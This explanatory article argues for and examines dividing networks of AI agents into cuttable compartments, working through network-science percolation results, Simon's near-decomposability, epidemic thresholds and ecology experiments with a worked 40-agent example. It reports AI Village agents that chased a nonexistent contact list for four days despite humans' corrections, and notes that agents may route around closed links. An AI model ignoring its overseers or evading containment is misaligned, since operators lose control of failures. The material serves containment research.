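# Dividing networks of AI agents into compartments to contain failures

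## The proposal and the argument for it

Dividing a network of AI agents into compartments is a proposed way to limit the damage when one of the agents goes wrong. The network's operator sorts the agents into groups, keeps the connections between groups few, and maintains the ability to cut off any group. If a fault appears, the operator isolates the group where it started, then any other group it may have reached, and lets the rest keep working. Part of the case for this comes from network science, which studies how the pattern of connections in a system affects what the system does. Researchers showed that a network of dense groups with few links between them can break up into separate groups when an attacker removes the nodes that join them. Their work was about connectivity in general, with airports and brain networks among the examples. Applying it to AI agents requires several further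 claims, any of which could be false.

### Agents and the ways they affect one another

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that works in a loop. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. The tools matter for safety because they can turn a mistake in the model's output directly into an action. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists reading files, browsing the web and coordinating with other agents among the things such systems now do.

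Agents affect one another when one sends another a message, hands it part of a task and uses the result, or writes to a file that the other later reads. Reid and colleagues count any such channel as a link, and they describe a case in which an error spread mainly through a file. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, four agents were organising an event in mid-2025. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. Another, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name in the shared storage. Every agent that then came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, though humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

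An agent network is a set of agents together with all the paths, including shared files, by which one can affect another. Large networks built on purpose are still unusual in ordinary business. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found many agents but few organisations that connected them by design. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent assigns subtasks to several others.

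### Modules, bridges and the giant component

Suppose a firm runs 40 agents in four teams of ten. The data team collects market figures, the writing team turns them into reports, the checking team reviews the reports, and the client team sends them out and answers questions. In network science, each agent is a node and each path between two agents is a link. Every agent can message every other agent in its team, which makes 45 links per team and 180 in all. Only four links run between teams, in a ring: data to writing, writing to checking, checking to client, and client back to data for questions that need new figures. Messages can pass both ways along each link. A different pair of agents handles each link between teams, so eight agents, two per team, have a contact outside their own team.

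Each team is a module, a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the network. The eight agents with outside contacts are bridges. At the start, all 40 agents form one connected network. Network scientists call a connected part with a sizeable share of all the nodes a giant component, and they treat its disappearance as the sign that a network has broken up.

How easily that happens depends on which agents fail. If eight agents fail at random, on average fewer than two of them will be bridges, and the ring can lose any one of its four links without splitting. If a targeted attack, which removes nodes chosen for their position, takes out all eight bridges, the network splits into four groups of eight, and the agents within each group can still reach one another. Shai, Kenett and colleagues (2014), in *Resilience of modular complex networks*, worked out the general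 case for large random networks and found the same pattern when there are few enough modules. Above a critical number of modules, the attack also damages the modules internally.

A compartment is a deliberately created module with limited links to the rest of the network, which the operator can cut. The firm's four teams become compartments once it can close each of the four links between them. It can then isolate a team without removing any agents. For example, closing the data team's two outside links separates its ten agents from the other thirty, while the agents within each group stay connected.

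### An older root: rooms with imperfect walls

The economist Herbert Simon described systems of this sort decades before anyone attacked a network model. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". Simon concluded that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and depends only on their overall state over a long one. Levin's introduction to the paper, *The Architect of Complexity*, counts modularity among the ideas that Simon's paper brought together.

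Simon's illustration was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, each room has settled at one temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon thought the boundaries between departments in an organisation worked much like the walls, since people mostly deal with colleagues in their own department.

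Simon was not writing about faults, but his example suggests that dividing a network into modules would delay a fault without stopping it, as walls delay heat. In the firm, any data agent is one step from its nine teammates and five steps from an ordinary agent in the checking team, on the far side of the ring. A wrong figure will usually spread through the data team well before it reaches the checkers, but it can still reach them. Modularity alone only gives the operator some time, so the proposal also requires cutting links.

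Another of Simon's examples is closer to damage control. Two watchmakers build watches of about a thousand parts, and whenever the telephone rings, the piece they are working on falls apart. One assembles each watch in a single run, while the other builds stable subassemblies of about ten elements and then joins them. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred each time a part is added, the first watchmaker loses about 100 parts' worth of work per call and the second about five. The subassemblies reduce the work lost to each call without changing how often the telephone rings.

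### Containment

With agents, too, prevention makes a fault less likely, while containment limits how many agents it reaches once it exists. Testing the data agents before use is prevention, and closing the data team's outside links after one of its agents enters a wrong figure is containment. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty specialists, treats containing a cascade as a separate problem from anticipating one, and says that designing the containment requires reasoning about the network around an agent as well as the agent itself.

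To be useful, containment has to cover more than the single faulty agent but less than the whole system. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a test smart-home system in which an assistant read a corrupted schedule for the household devices. Blocking the source of the schedule afterwards did not stop the faulty lamp commands, because the assistant already had the bad entry in memory. Blocking every device command did stop them, but it also blocked an unrelated automation agent that had never read the schedule.

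Compartments give the operator ready-made places to cut the network. Suppose the wrong figure starts in the data team. If the firm closes that team's two outside links before the figure gets out, at most ten agents will have it. If the figure has already reached the writing team, the firm also closes the link between writing and checking, which limits the spread to twenty agents and leaves the checking and client teams connected to each other. Without divisions, the only natural limit is all forty agents. Cutting off compartments one after another, starting with those the operator believes are affected, is called sequential isolation.

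Developers already use some parts of this proposal. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) treats modularity as the factor that determines whether a behaviour stays local or spreads, and the companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) collects examples of separation in practice. OWASP, a software security organisation, recommends a fixed limit on how far a failure can spread. Anthropic's service for running agents limits how many can work at once in a session and keeps each sub-agent's working context separate. Tencent Cloud gives each agent its own operating system kernel, so that a failure in one does not bring down others on the same machine. These measures mostly isolate individual agents or limit their number. The compartment proposal isolates teams of agents, lets the members of each team cooperate freely, and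 adds a procedure for closing the teams off in turn.

### The argument in six premises

Simon warned that a comparison between unlike systems can mislead as easily as help, depending on whether the likeness is significant or superficial. Set out in full, the step from network science to agent design looks like this:

1. A modular network under targeted attack comes apart module by module, and the modules stay intact.
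2. Cutting a module's links stops the harm at its edge.
3. The links the operator knows about are all the links there are.
4. The operator can find the affected compartment and cut it off in time.
5. The agents do not defeat the division by their own responses.
6. The protection is worth the work lost.

Therefore operators should divide agent networks into compartments.

No single source makes the whole argument. Shai and colleagues supply the first premise, with its condition on the number of modules. The other five premises are needed to apply the network result to AI agents. Without them, the result shows only that someone can take the system apart, which is not a reason to do so.

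Premise 2 needs to be stated separately because harm can remain in a network after its connections are cut. Once the firm closes the data team's links, no more wrong figures get out, but those already in a draft report stay there. Closing the links may even cause new problems if questions that the data team used to answer pile up on agents with other work to do.

Premise 3 concerns the designer's map of the system. The firm may close all four links in the ring while the data and client teams go on reading the same folder, which nobody drew as a link because nobody sends messages through it. A path that exists in the system but is missing from the map is a hidden link. The empty file in the AI Village shows how much a hidden link can carry. Simon noticed that where interactions run through special channels of communication, physical distance is a poor guide to who belongs with whom. This applies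 strongly to software, where two agents on the same server may have no contact and two on different continents may share a folder.

Premise 4 introduces time as a factor. A few steps separate the data team from everyone else, and Reid and colleagues point out that agents work at machine speed, so a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can intervene. The operator also has to isolate the right team. If the operator isolated the checkers because they were the first to notice something odd, the wrong figure could still spread among the other three teams.

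Premise 5 has no counterpart in Simon's building, because heat does not search for another route when one is blocked. A writing agent that loses its link to the data team still has a report to finish, so it may request the figures from the client team through the checkers. This would restore the connection that the firm has just closed, even though the agent has no ill intent in the ordinary sense. An agent under an attacker's influence may do the same on purpose.

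If premises 2 to 5 all hold, containment works, but the firm loses some of the network's capacity. It loses capacity every day, because four links carry less than forty would, and it loses more at each cut, including cuts made on false alarms. Premise 6 can therefore fail even if every cut does exactly what it should.

Dividing a network has some value if it halves the number of agents a fault reaches, even though premise 2, read strictly, is false. The conclusion also weakens, from a rule for agent networks in general to advice for those where leaks between compartments are small and the stakes are high.

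### The attacker's result in the operator's hands

In the original research, an attacker isolates modules of a network such as an airport system or a power grid. The network's operator wants the giant component, the largest connected part of the network, to survive, so each module that is cut off is a loss. Under the proposal, the operator does the isolating, which also changes several other things.

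An attacker succeeds when no large connected part remains, but the firm wants to separate one team and keep the other thirty agents working together. It would close all four links only as a last resort. An attacker on the ring needs to know where the bridges are and can remove them in any order. The firm also needs to know where the fault is, because a cut in the wrong place disrupts work without containing anything.

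The word "intact" can also mislead, because in the network model it means only that a module's nodes can still reach one another. Ten data agents that have all copied the same wrong figure would still form an intact module. The victim of an attack can rebuild from the modules that survive. For the firm, however, the isolated module is the one it trusts least, so it has to judge success by the condition of the other three, which connectivity does not measure.

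Shai and colleagues suggested using their result defensively, by vaccinating people who link distant communities, such as business travellers, to stop an epidemic efficiently. This is a precedent for placing defences at the links between communities, but a vaccine blocks only the disease and lets the traveller keep travelling, whereas closing the link between the data and writing teams blocks correct figures along with wrong ones. A closer equivalent would be a gateway, a controlled point through which everything entering or leaving a compartment must pass and where the operator can refuse some of it. A gateway that could reliably separate wrong figures from right ones would make most cuts unnecessary.

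Having few bridges also helps the original attacker as much as it helps the firm. An outsider who disables those eight agents breaks up the network without touching the other 32, so a firm that adopts compartments has to guard its bridges more closely than its other agents.

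## How a modular network comes apart under attack

The argument's first premise is that a targeted attack splits a modular network into its modules but leaves the modules themselves intact. Shai and colleagues worked out when this happens in large random networks. It depends on how many links run between the modules, and they use "intact" in a fairly weak sense.

### Building the network and attacking it

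Shai and colleagues sort a large number of nodes into m modules of equal size and then link the nodes at random. Two nodes in the same module are alpha times as likely to be linked as two nodes in different modules, where alpha is greater than 1.

There are more outsiders, however. In a network of ten equal modules, each node has about nine times as many outsiders as fellow members to link to. If k_intra is the average number of links a node has inside its module, and k_inter the average number it has to other modules, then approximately

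k_intra / k_inter = alpha / (m − 1)

The two averages add up to the mean degree, the average number of links per node. Shai and colleagues hold the mean degree fixed while they vary m, so a network with more modules has more links between modules and fewer inside them.

Because the links are random, some nodes have several outside links and others have none. The share with none is exp(−k_inter), and the remaining 1 − exp(−k_inter) are bridges. The simulated attacker knows which nodes are bridges and removes only those, in random order. Removing a bridge destroys all its links, including those inside its own module.

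### Why there are two outcomes

Suppose the attacker removes every bridge. Each module keeps a fraction exp(−k_inter) of its nodes. A link survives only if the nodes at both ends do, so each surviving node has on average k_intra × exp(−k_inter) links left. By a classical result of the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, a random network has a giant component only if its nodes have more than one link each on average. Shekhtman and Havlin (2018), in *Percolation of hierarchical networks and networks of networks*, use this to test whether the modules outlast their bridges, which they do if

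k_intra × exp(−k_inter) ≥ 1

When the condition holds, the attacker has to remove nearly all the bridges to destroy the giant component, and each module remains a separate connected piece. When the condition does not hold, the modules break apart internally while some bridges are still standing, and the whole network collapses together. The outcome changes at the critical number of modules, m*, where the left side of the condition equals one.

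Above m*, the share q of bridges still standing at the moment of collapse solves a quadratic equation. Shekhtman, Shai and Havlin (2015), in *Resilience of Networks Formed of Interdependent Modular Networks*, derive a general version. For a single network, with E short for exp(−k_inter), it reduces to

k_intra k_inter E q² + (k_intra + k_inter − k_intra E − k_intra k_inter E) q + (k_intra E − 1) = 0

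If k_intra E is exactly one, the last bracket is zero and so is q, which is the condition above again.

The values in the table come from these formulas, applied to networks with a mean degree of 4 and an alpha of 100. Shai and colleagues used the same settings in simulations with 600,000 nodes.

| Modules | k_intra | k_inter | Bridges as a share of all nodes | Average links per surviving node with all bridges gone | Share of bridges the attacker must remove |
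|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 28% | 2.64 | all |
| 38 | 2.92 | 1.08 | 66% | 0.99 | nearly all |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 86% | 0.27 | 78% |

With ten modules, the attacker breaks up the network by removing 28% of its nodes. With a hundred, the attacker has to remove 67%, close to the 75% that random removal would take. The hundred-module network is much harder to break up because half of its links run between modules, which makes it barely modular.

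For a mean degree of 4, Shai and colleagues give the critical value of k_inter as 1.0738, regardless of alpha. This makes m* 37.7 when alpha is 100. In general, m* is about 1 + 0.37 × alpha, so it is between four and five modules when alpha is 10. This fits their simulations with that alpha, in which large modules separated whole from the giant component in networks with four modules but not in those with six.

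### More compartments mean more bridges

The table shows designers the risk of dividing a network too finely. If alpha stays the same, each extra compartment gives every node more nodes outside its compartment to link to, so the share of bridges rises until most nodes have an outside contact. Raising alpha in step with the number of compartments avoids this, but makes links between any two compartments increasingly rare.

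The firm with 40 agents faces a similar problem. Eight of its agents, or 20%, are bridges. If the firm split all 40 agents into eight teams of five, again joined in a ring, 16 would be bridges, or 40%. With twenty teams of two, every agent would be a bridge. The firm could add more teams of ten to the ring without raising the share above 20%, since each team would still need only two bridges. The number of compartments therefore matters less than the share of each compartment's members that deal with the outside.

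The firm also has an advantage over the simulated attacker, because it can close links without removing agents. In the network of a hundred modules, removing all the bridges destroys the modules. Closing all the links between modules instead would leave each node with about two links inside its own module, enough to keep roughly 80% of the module connected. But the firm would have to close half of all the links in the network, compared with 8% when there are ten modules. As the number of compartments grows, closing the links between them would therefore become very disruptive well before it made the modules fall apart.

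In the first premise, "intact" means that a module still has a connected core, which can be small. When Shai and colleagues attacked a network of four modules with an alpha of 10, they described the modules left in the giant component near the end as almost intact, though those modules contained only 14.6% of their original nodes. About 60% of the nodes in that network are bridges, which the attack removes. They were comparing the result with random removal, which leaves much less of each module. In the ten-module example from the table, about 65% of each module's original nodes are still connected after all the bridges have gone. An operator who closes links instead can keep more of each module, because the bridge nodes don't have to be removed.

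### Parting without an attacker

Modules can also lose contact with one another when nobody targets the bridges between them. Gross, Vaknin and colleagues (2020), in *Two transitions in spatial modular networks*, modelled a country as a square grid of cities, each a dense random network with a few links to its four neighbours. When they removed nodes at random, the network broke down in two stages. First the cities became disconnected from one another while each stayed connected internally. After many more removals, each city broke up as well.

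In their explanation of why the cities separate, a link between two cities is useful only if both its end nodes are in the main connected part of their own city. As random damage shrinks that part in each city, more of the links between cities become useless. The grid of cities breaks up when the chance that two neighbouring cities have no useful link reaches one half, the known threshold for a square grid whose links fail at random.

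Suppose each city has 10,000 nodes, an average of four internal links per node, and ten links to the outside. According to the formula, the cities separate from one another once 41% of all nodes have been removed. The main part of each city then still holds about half of the city's original nodes. The cities collapse only when 75% of the nodes have been removed. Between those points, the network consists of separate working cities, as the first premise describes.

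In the earlier model, by contrast, random damage did not separate the modules, probably because many more links joined them. Shai and colleagues found that when random removal had reduced the giant component to a tenth of the network, the component still contained nodes from every module. Their network had 600,000 nodes in ten modules, with about 2,200 links between each pair of modules at the start, and random damage is very unlikely to break all of those links before the modules themselves collapse. In the grid, two neighbouring cities share two or three links on average. When Gross and colleagues made links between cities plentiful, the two breakdowns merged into one.

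Agent networks on the scale of the firm's are more like the grid of cities, because a single link joins each pair of neighbouring teams. That makes teams easy to isolate, whether through an attack or through an ordinary breakdown, such as two agents crashing in the wrong places and splitting the ring.

### When nodes need two networks at once

Many systems have more than one kind of connection. A power station may need both the electricity grid and a communication network to keep running. Kfir-Cohen, Ben Porath and colleagues (2026), in *Two phase transitions in modular multiplex networks*, extended the grid of cities to this case. Each node has two sets of links, or layers, and works only while it belongs to the giant component in both. They again removed nodes at random and found that the modules separate from one another before they collapse.

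The second layer makes the system more fragile. With cities of the same size and the same number of links per layer as in the example above, the cities lose contact with each other when about 29% of nodes have been removed, and the system collapses at 39%, according to the formulas. With one layer, the figures were 41% and 75%. A manager who saw the cities lose contact would therefore have much less warning of the collapse.

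The second layer can also make the modules separate suddenly. When random damage cuts off a small cluster of nodes in one layer, those nodes stop working, so their links in the other layer fail too. This cuts off more nodes there, and the damage spreads back to the first layer. The damage stays local and the modules separate gradually if they have links only to their neighbours. But if modules have links to others at any distance, the damage can reach the whole system, and Kfir-Cohen and colleagues found that the modules then separate all at once. Close to the threshold, the cascade continues steadily for a long time before the network breaks apart.

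Targeted attacks have a similar effect. Shekhtman and colleagues removed the bridges from one of several interdependent networks and found that the modules separated abruptly, then collapsed abruptly. Fewer modules could survive the loss of their bridges, because a module also loses nodes when nodes in the other networks fail. With two networks, surviving nodes need an average of about 2.46 internal links each, instead of one. The ten-module network in the table, with 2.64, is just above this threshold. At a mean degree of 4 and an alpha of 100, the higher threshold lowers m* from about 38 to about 12.

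None of these researchers modelled AI agents, but an agent that needs both messages from other agents and access to shared storage resembles a node in two layers. If the comparison holds, an operator who counts only the message links would overestimate how many compartments the system can support.

### Attacks on real networks

Real networks have neither equal modules nor random links, so the theory might not carry over to them. Requião da Cunha, González-Avella and Gonçalves (2015), in *Fast Fragmentation of Networks Using Module-Based Attacks*, tested attacks on bridges in ten of them, including power lines, roads, airports, proteins and social media accounts. Their procedure has five steps:

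1. Use a standard algorithm to sort the network into modules.
2. List every node with a link to another module.
3. Rank the list by betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node.
4. Remove the nodes in that order. Skip any node whose outside links have already gone because the nodes at their other ends have.
5. Also skip any node that is no longer in the largest connected piece.

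The most striking result came from the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 generators, transformers and substations joined by 6,594 power lines. Removing 142 of these nodes, less than 3%, left no connected piece with more than about 210 nodes. Removing the same number chosen by betweenness alone, or by number of links, left more than 4,000 connected.

Only about 3% of the grid's lines, or about 220, run between its modules. An operator who could open all those lines would separate the modules without removing any substations, and the largest piece would hold about 5% of the nodes. The simulation models only connectivity, not the flow of electricity, so it leaves out the overloads that can follow when power takes another route.

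The method worked best on the most modular networks. Researchers usually measure modularity with a score called Q, the share of links inside modules minus the share expected if the links were random. The power grid scored 0.94, while the network of US airports scored only 0.35. When the attack on the airport network ended, a connected piece with 10% of the airports remained.

A sample of Facebook friendships was an exception. Its modularity was high, at 0.81, but attacking its bridges was hardly more effective than attacking its best-connected users, because they were the same people. Each module consisted mostly of users linked to one central account, so little of the module stayed connected without that account. Removing five accounts broke the whole network into pieces no larger than about 6% of it. This matters for agent systems in which one coordinating agent hands out all the work,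 because removing the coordinator fragments its team, even if the team looks like a neat module on a diagram.

*Critical tipping point distinguishing two types of transitions in modular network structures* (Shai, Kenett and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the original model, raises the related concern that a few nodes can be enough to hold all the modules together in networks where some nodes have far more links than others. An attack on those few nodes puts the whole system at risk.

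### Does it happen one module at a time?

The proposal relies on cutting off compartments in sequence, but in the tests on real networks, much of the "module by module" sequence came from the attacker's choices rather than from the network itself. Requião da Cunha and colleagues ranked the bridges in advance and always attacked the largest remaining piece. A different rule would have detached the modules in a different order.

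The random networks show what happens when the attacker has no such rule. Suppose the attacker removes bridges in random order from the network of 600,000 nodes and ten modules. A link between modules survives only if both of its bridges do, so when 95% of the bridges are gone, about one link in 400 remains. That still leaves five or six links between each pair of modules, easily enough to keep all ten connected. When only 1% of the bridges are left, about ten links between modules remain in the entire network, and the modules start to separate. No module separates for most of the attack, and then they all separate within a very short stretch at the end.

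Attacks on links show the same delay on a smaller scale. When Requião da Cunha and colleagues removed links between modules instead of nodes, the largest connected piece in some networks hardly shrank at first, and then large modules broke off in quick succession. A module with ten outside links is still connected after losing nine, so an operator who closes most of a compartment's links reduces the traffic across its boundary but does not isolate it.

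Modules that differ from one another can also break up in sequence without an attacker choosing the order. Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2018), in *Smeared phase transitions in percolation on real complex networks*, joined random networks of different sizes and densities by single links, and tested how well they held together with different shares of their links removed at random. The sparse modules broke up after less damage than the dense ones. They found similar patterns in the Polish power grid, which suggests that its modules also differ in density. However, these modules broke up internally, in order of density, while an operator trying to contain a fault needs to separate modules that still work, starting from wherever the fault is.

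Networks with nested modules break up in a more useful sequence. Shekhtman and Havlin studied networks in which neighbourhoods form cities and cities form states. Their attacker removes the nodes with links between states first, then those with links between cities, and so on down. One six-level network split in five abrupt steps, first into halves, then into quarters, and eventually into 32 modules. Each step requires the remaining parts to have enough internal links to survive. In a similar network with fewer links at the lowest level, the parts broke up before the last step was complete. Without enough internal links at any level, the communities fail "in tandem". Even when the parts survive, all the modules at a given level separate from one another at the same time.

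The network results therefore support a narrower claim than the first premise suggests. If few links join a module to the rest of the network, someone who knows where those links are can detach the module and leave the rest connected. The results don't show that modules detach one by one unless someone chooses to remove them that way, and they don't give an operator a way to choose which module to isolate first.

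### Modularity as a weakness

Most researchers who study these attacks want the network to stay connected, so they treat modularity as a defect, which is the opposite of the lesson in the proposal.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Modularity affects the robustness of scale-free model and real-world social networks*, built networks of 10,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. They gradually replaced links between modules with links inside them, and attacked the network at each stage. With five modules, the network shrank smoothly under attack if it had fewer than about 24 links inside modules for every link between them, but broke up abruptly above that ratio. As modularity rose further, the best targets were no longer the nodes with the most links but those with the highest betweenness, which tend to be the nodes that connect modules.

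The firm's ring has 45 links inside teams for every link between teams. The threshold of 24 may not apply to the ring, which is a much smaller network of a different kind, but it has the same imbalance that made the larger networks fragile.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at 12 real social networks, including groups of Facebook pages, a network of co-authors and an organisation's email traffic. The more modular networks were less robust to attacks on nodes with high betweenness. The researchers found no sudden drop in robustness at any particular level of modularity, but suggested that other differences between the networks may have hidden one.

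Hayashi and Ogawa (2025), in *Universal vulnerability in strong modular networks with various degree distributions*, tested whether spreading links more evenly among the nodes could make up for this weakness. They built networks ranging from those with a few heavily linked hubs to those whose nodes had nearly equal numbers of links. The networks had between five and 200 modules and the same total number of links. Without strong modules, the more equal networks survived attacks better. Once modularity rose above about 0.8, every type became extremely vulnerable to attacks on its bridges. They recommend weaker communities, with a better balance between links inside and outside them.

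The 0.8 figure does not translate directly into a limit for small systems, because modularity depends on the number of modules as well as on how well separated they are. Four equal modules can score at most 0.75, even with no links between them. The firm's ring scores about 0.73, close to that maximum. If the firm took 0.8 as a safety limit, it would wrongly conclude that its four teams were well connected.

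Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves (2017), in *Performance of attack strategies on modular networks*, make a similar recommendation for the European power grid. They treat a network as having stopped working once all of its modules have separated, which they call the deactivation point, even though the modules are still connected internally. To make the grid safer, they suggest rewiring some of the lines inside modules to create more bridges between modules, whereas someone designing compartments would want fewer bridges.

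These studies count every separation as damage, including those an operator would make on purpose, so their measurements do not conflict with the proposal, and some support it. Before each attack, Hayashi and Ogawa calculated the network's algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected it is. Among the most modular networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with robustness. They also explain that epidemics and information both spread quickly when the value is high. The low algebraic connectivity that makes a strongly modular network easy to break up should therefore also slow whatever spreads through it.

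The objection still partly applies to the firm, because its teams need to work together on ordinary days, and an attack or a chance failure at the bridges would cut them off from one another.

The firm could reduce this risk by giving each pair of neighbouring teams a second link, handled by two other agents. The failure of one agent would then not break the connection between any two teams. The number of bridges would rise from eight to 16, and the firm would have to close four links instead of two to isolate a team. This is a minor drawback if the firm can close all four at once, but the team stays connected if the firm overlooks one.

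## What a cut stops: infection, persuasion and overload compared

Breaking up a modular network changes which nodes can reach one another, but containment also depends on what travels between them. The argument's second premise is that cutting a module's links stops the harm at its edge. Research on diseases, animal groups and power grids suggests that this holds much better for some kinds of harm than for others.

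An infection can pass through a single contact, while a belief may take hold only when several contacts already share it. An overload spreads when a component passes its excess load to its neighbours. Cutting the links stops an infection or a belief from crossing, but it can make an overload worse.

### Infection and the two-level threshold

In simple contagion, one exposure can be enough to pass something on. A wrong figure would spread this way if every agent that received it copied it without checking. Epidemiologists measure such spread by the reproduction number, the average number of further cases that one case causes early in an outbreak. The outbreak can grow only if this number is above one.

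In a divided population, it helps to count affected compartments instead of affected individuals. Suppose a fault enters a compartment and spreads inside it to μ agents on average, including the first. Each of those agents then passes the fault to an average of r agents in other compartments. Early on, almost every other compartment is still clean, so each outward transmission starts a new local outbreak. The average number of further compartments that one affected compartment affects is therefore

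R* = μ × r

*Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing* (Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba, 1997) derives this threshold for diseases that spread more easily within households or other groups than between them. It shows that a large outbreak is possible only if R* is greater than one.

If local outbreaks affect six agents on average and each affected agent makes 0.1 outward transmissions, R* is 0.6. The first compartment affects 0.6 others on average, those affect another 0.36, and so on. The total averages 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 compartments, or about 15 agents. With 0.2 outward transmissions per agent, R* is 1.2 and the sum has no limit, so the fault can spread widely. It could still die out by chance, and would do so about 69% of the time if every local outbreak affected exactly six agents and the outward transmissions were independent.

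Close to the threshold, a partial cut can be enough. If all the outside links carry similar traffic, closing half of them in the second case lowers R* from 1.2 to 0.6. R* falls by the same amount if the operator completely isolates each affected compartment after it has made half of its outward transmissions.

The size of a compartment limits R*, because an outbreak within it cannot affect more agents than the compartment contains. In teams of ten, R* stays below one as long as each affected agent transmits the fault outside its team fewer than 0.1 times on average, even if every fault spreads to the whole team.

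The formula assumes that there are many compartments and that an outward transmission can land in any of them. The firm's ring of four teams is too small for that, but the odds are easy to work out directly. Suppose a wrong figure has spread throughout the data team and has an even chance of crossing each link it reaches. It will reach between two and three teams on average, counting the data team, and all four about 31% of the time.

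### Large compartments need an almost perfect boundary

Ball and colleagues illustrate the threshold with groups of 1,000 people, such as schools. Each case infects about three others inside the group and one outside it. An outbreak that starts with a random member affects about 900 people on average, so R* is about 900. Cutting 99% of the contacts between groups would still leave R* at about nine.

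The paper then compares two ways of vaccinating 80% of the population. Vaccinating everyone in 80% of the groups, chosen at random, reduces R* only to 180, because an outbreak in any of the remaining groups is as large as before. Vaccinating 80% of the people in every group also shrinks the local outbreaks, to an average of 2.5 cases, and R* falls to 0.5. But a large outbreak is possible again if coverage is only 50% in just one group in a hundred.

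The nearest equivalent to vaccination for agents would be a check that stops an agent from accepting a wrong figure. By the same arithmetic, a firm with large teams would gain more from putting the check on most agents in every team than on every agent in most teams. This doesn't count against isolating a whole team, because the operator who does so already has evidence of a fault there, while the vaccinators in the example don't know where the infection will start.

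Studies of real animal groups also suggest that moderate division does little to contain disease. *Unraveling the disease consequences and mechanisms of modular structure* (Sah and colleagues, 2017) used social networks from 43 species to model how disease spreads through a divided population. Over most of the range, modularity made little difference to the risk of disease. Outbreaks became smaller only beyond a threshold, at very high modularity, and they also lasted longer. Networks beyond the threshold had many subgroups, and animals mixed almost entirely within their own subgroup, which trapped infections in a few subgroups and delayed their spread to the rest.

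The two-level formula suggests why the threshold is so high. Suppose each case would infect 1.5 others on average in a population with no other cases. As the population becomes more divided, fewer infections cross between groups, but the local outbreaks grow. With groups of 1,000 and half of all infections crossing, the average local outbreak is four cases and R* is three. If only 1% cross, the average local outbreak is about 330 cases and R* is about five. R* falls below one only when fewer than about 0.2% cross. In groups of ten, where no outbreak can exceed ten cases, R* is below one if fewer than about 7% cross.

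This favours small compartments, provided that few of their members are bridges.

Some of the animal evidence is more encouraging. *Social structure contains epidemics and regulates individual roles in disease transmission* (2018) examined contact networks among badgers and found that social and spatial structure reduced the chance of a large epidemic. The results may differ because some populations are more strongly divided than others.

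The best place for controls also depends on how divided the population already is. In Georgetown University's *New Animal Infectious Disease Modeling Study Has Implications for Humans*, Shweta Bansal, who led the 43-species research, recommends controlling spread between communities when the divisions are weak and adding controls inside the communities when the divisions are strong. An operator whose compartments already have very few outside links may likewise gain more from checks inside them than from closing another link.

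### Experiments with springtails and seaweed

Most of this research uses models, but ecologists have also built modular networks of living things and disturbed them. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014) described an experiment with springtails, tiny soil animals that moved freely between connected patches. The researchers started every patch with the same number of animals and waited for the populations to settle, according to *Theory of modularity limiting disturbance effects found to be sound using springtails* (Yirka, 2017). They then removed most of the springtails from one patch and used image recognition to count the animals elsewhere.

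The researchers compared patches the same number of steps from the disturbed one. Those in the disturbed patch's module had fewer springtails than those in other modules. The comparison controls for distance, which might alone have protected patches in other modules because they tend to be further away. The published version, *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz and colleagues, 2017), reported that in highly modular networks the effect stayed within the module where it began.

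Modularity may also reduce the total population when nothing disturbs the network. The 2014 results showed no tendency for more modular networks to hold fewer animals, but the researchers' later simulations of the system did show this reduction. Sales-Pardo (2017), in *The Importance of Being Modular*, summarises the findings by noting that more modular networks had larger populations than less modular ones after a disturbance, but smaller populations without one. Whether the division is worthwhile therefore depends on how often something goes wrong.

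The springtail experiment is only a partial test of containment. The researchers emptied one patch, and springtails from nearby patches presumably moved in, which would spread the loss more thinly at each step. A wrong figure, however, stays just as wrong each time an agent copies it.

An experiment with seaweed is closer to an infection, since the harm could grow as it spread. In *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks*, Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025) laid out three networks on the rocky shore of an Italian island. Each had three modules of five small plots, joined by narrow corridors of seaweed. The researchers cleared four of the five plots in the central module, which let invasive algal turf move in. Turf cover in the cleared plots rose from about 30% after a year to about 70% in later years. The uncleared plot in the central module had significantly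 more turf than comparable plots in the neighbouring modules. In the team's simulations, the disturbance spread further in randomly connected networks than in modular ones.

The model had predicted that the protection would increase with distance from the cleared plots, but it did not. The researchers blamed waves and other disturbances at the edges of the networks. These can reach a plot without passing through any corridor, so a boundary between modules does not protect against them.

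### Persuasion and the need for several sources

Complex contagion spreads only with reinforcement from several neighbours. In a common model, a node adopts a belief once a certain share of its neighbours hold it, and never gives it up. Suppose the threshold in the firm is 40%, and four members of the data team, none with contacts outside it, become convinced that a false figure is correct. Each of the other members without outside contacts has nine contacts, and four of them, or 44%, are convinced. These members therefore all adopt the belief, and the team's two bridges, the members with outside contacts, soon follow.

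The writing agent that deals with the data team has ten contacts, but only one of them is convinced, so the belief stops at the edge of the data team even though the link is open. A simple contagion could have crossed that link with the first message.

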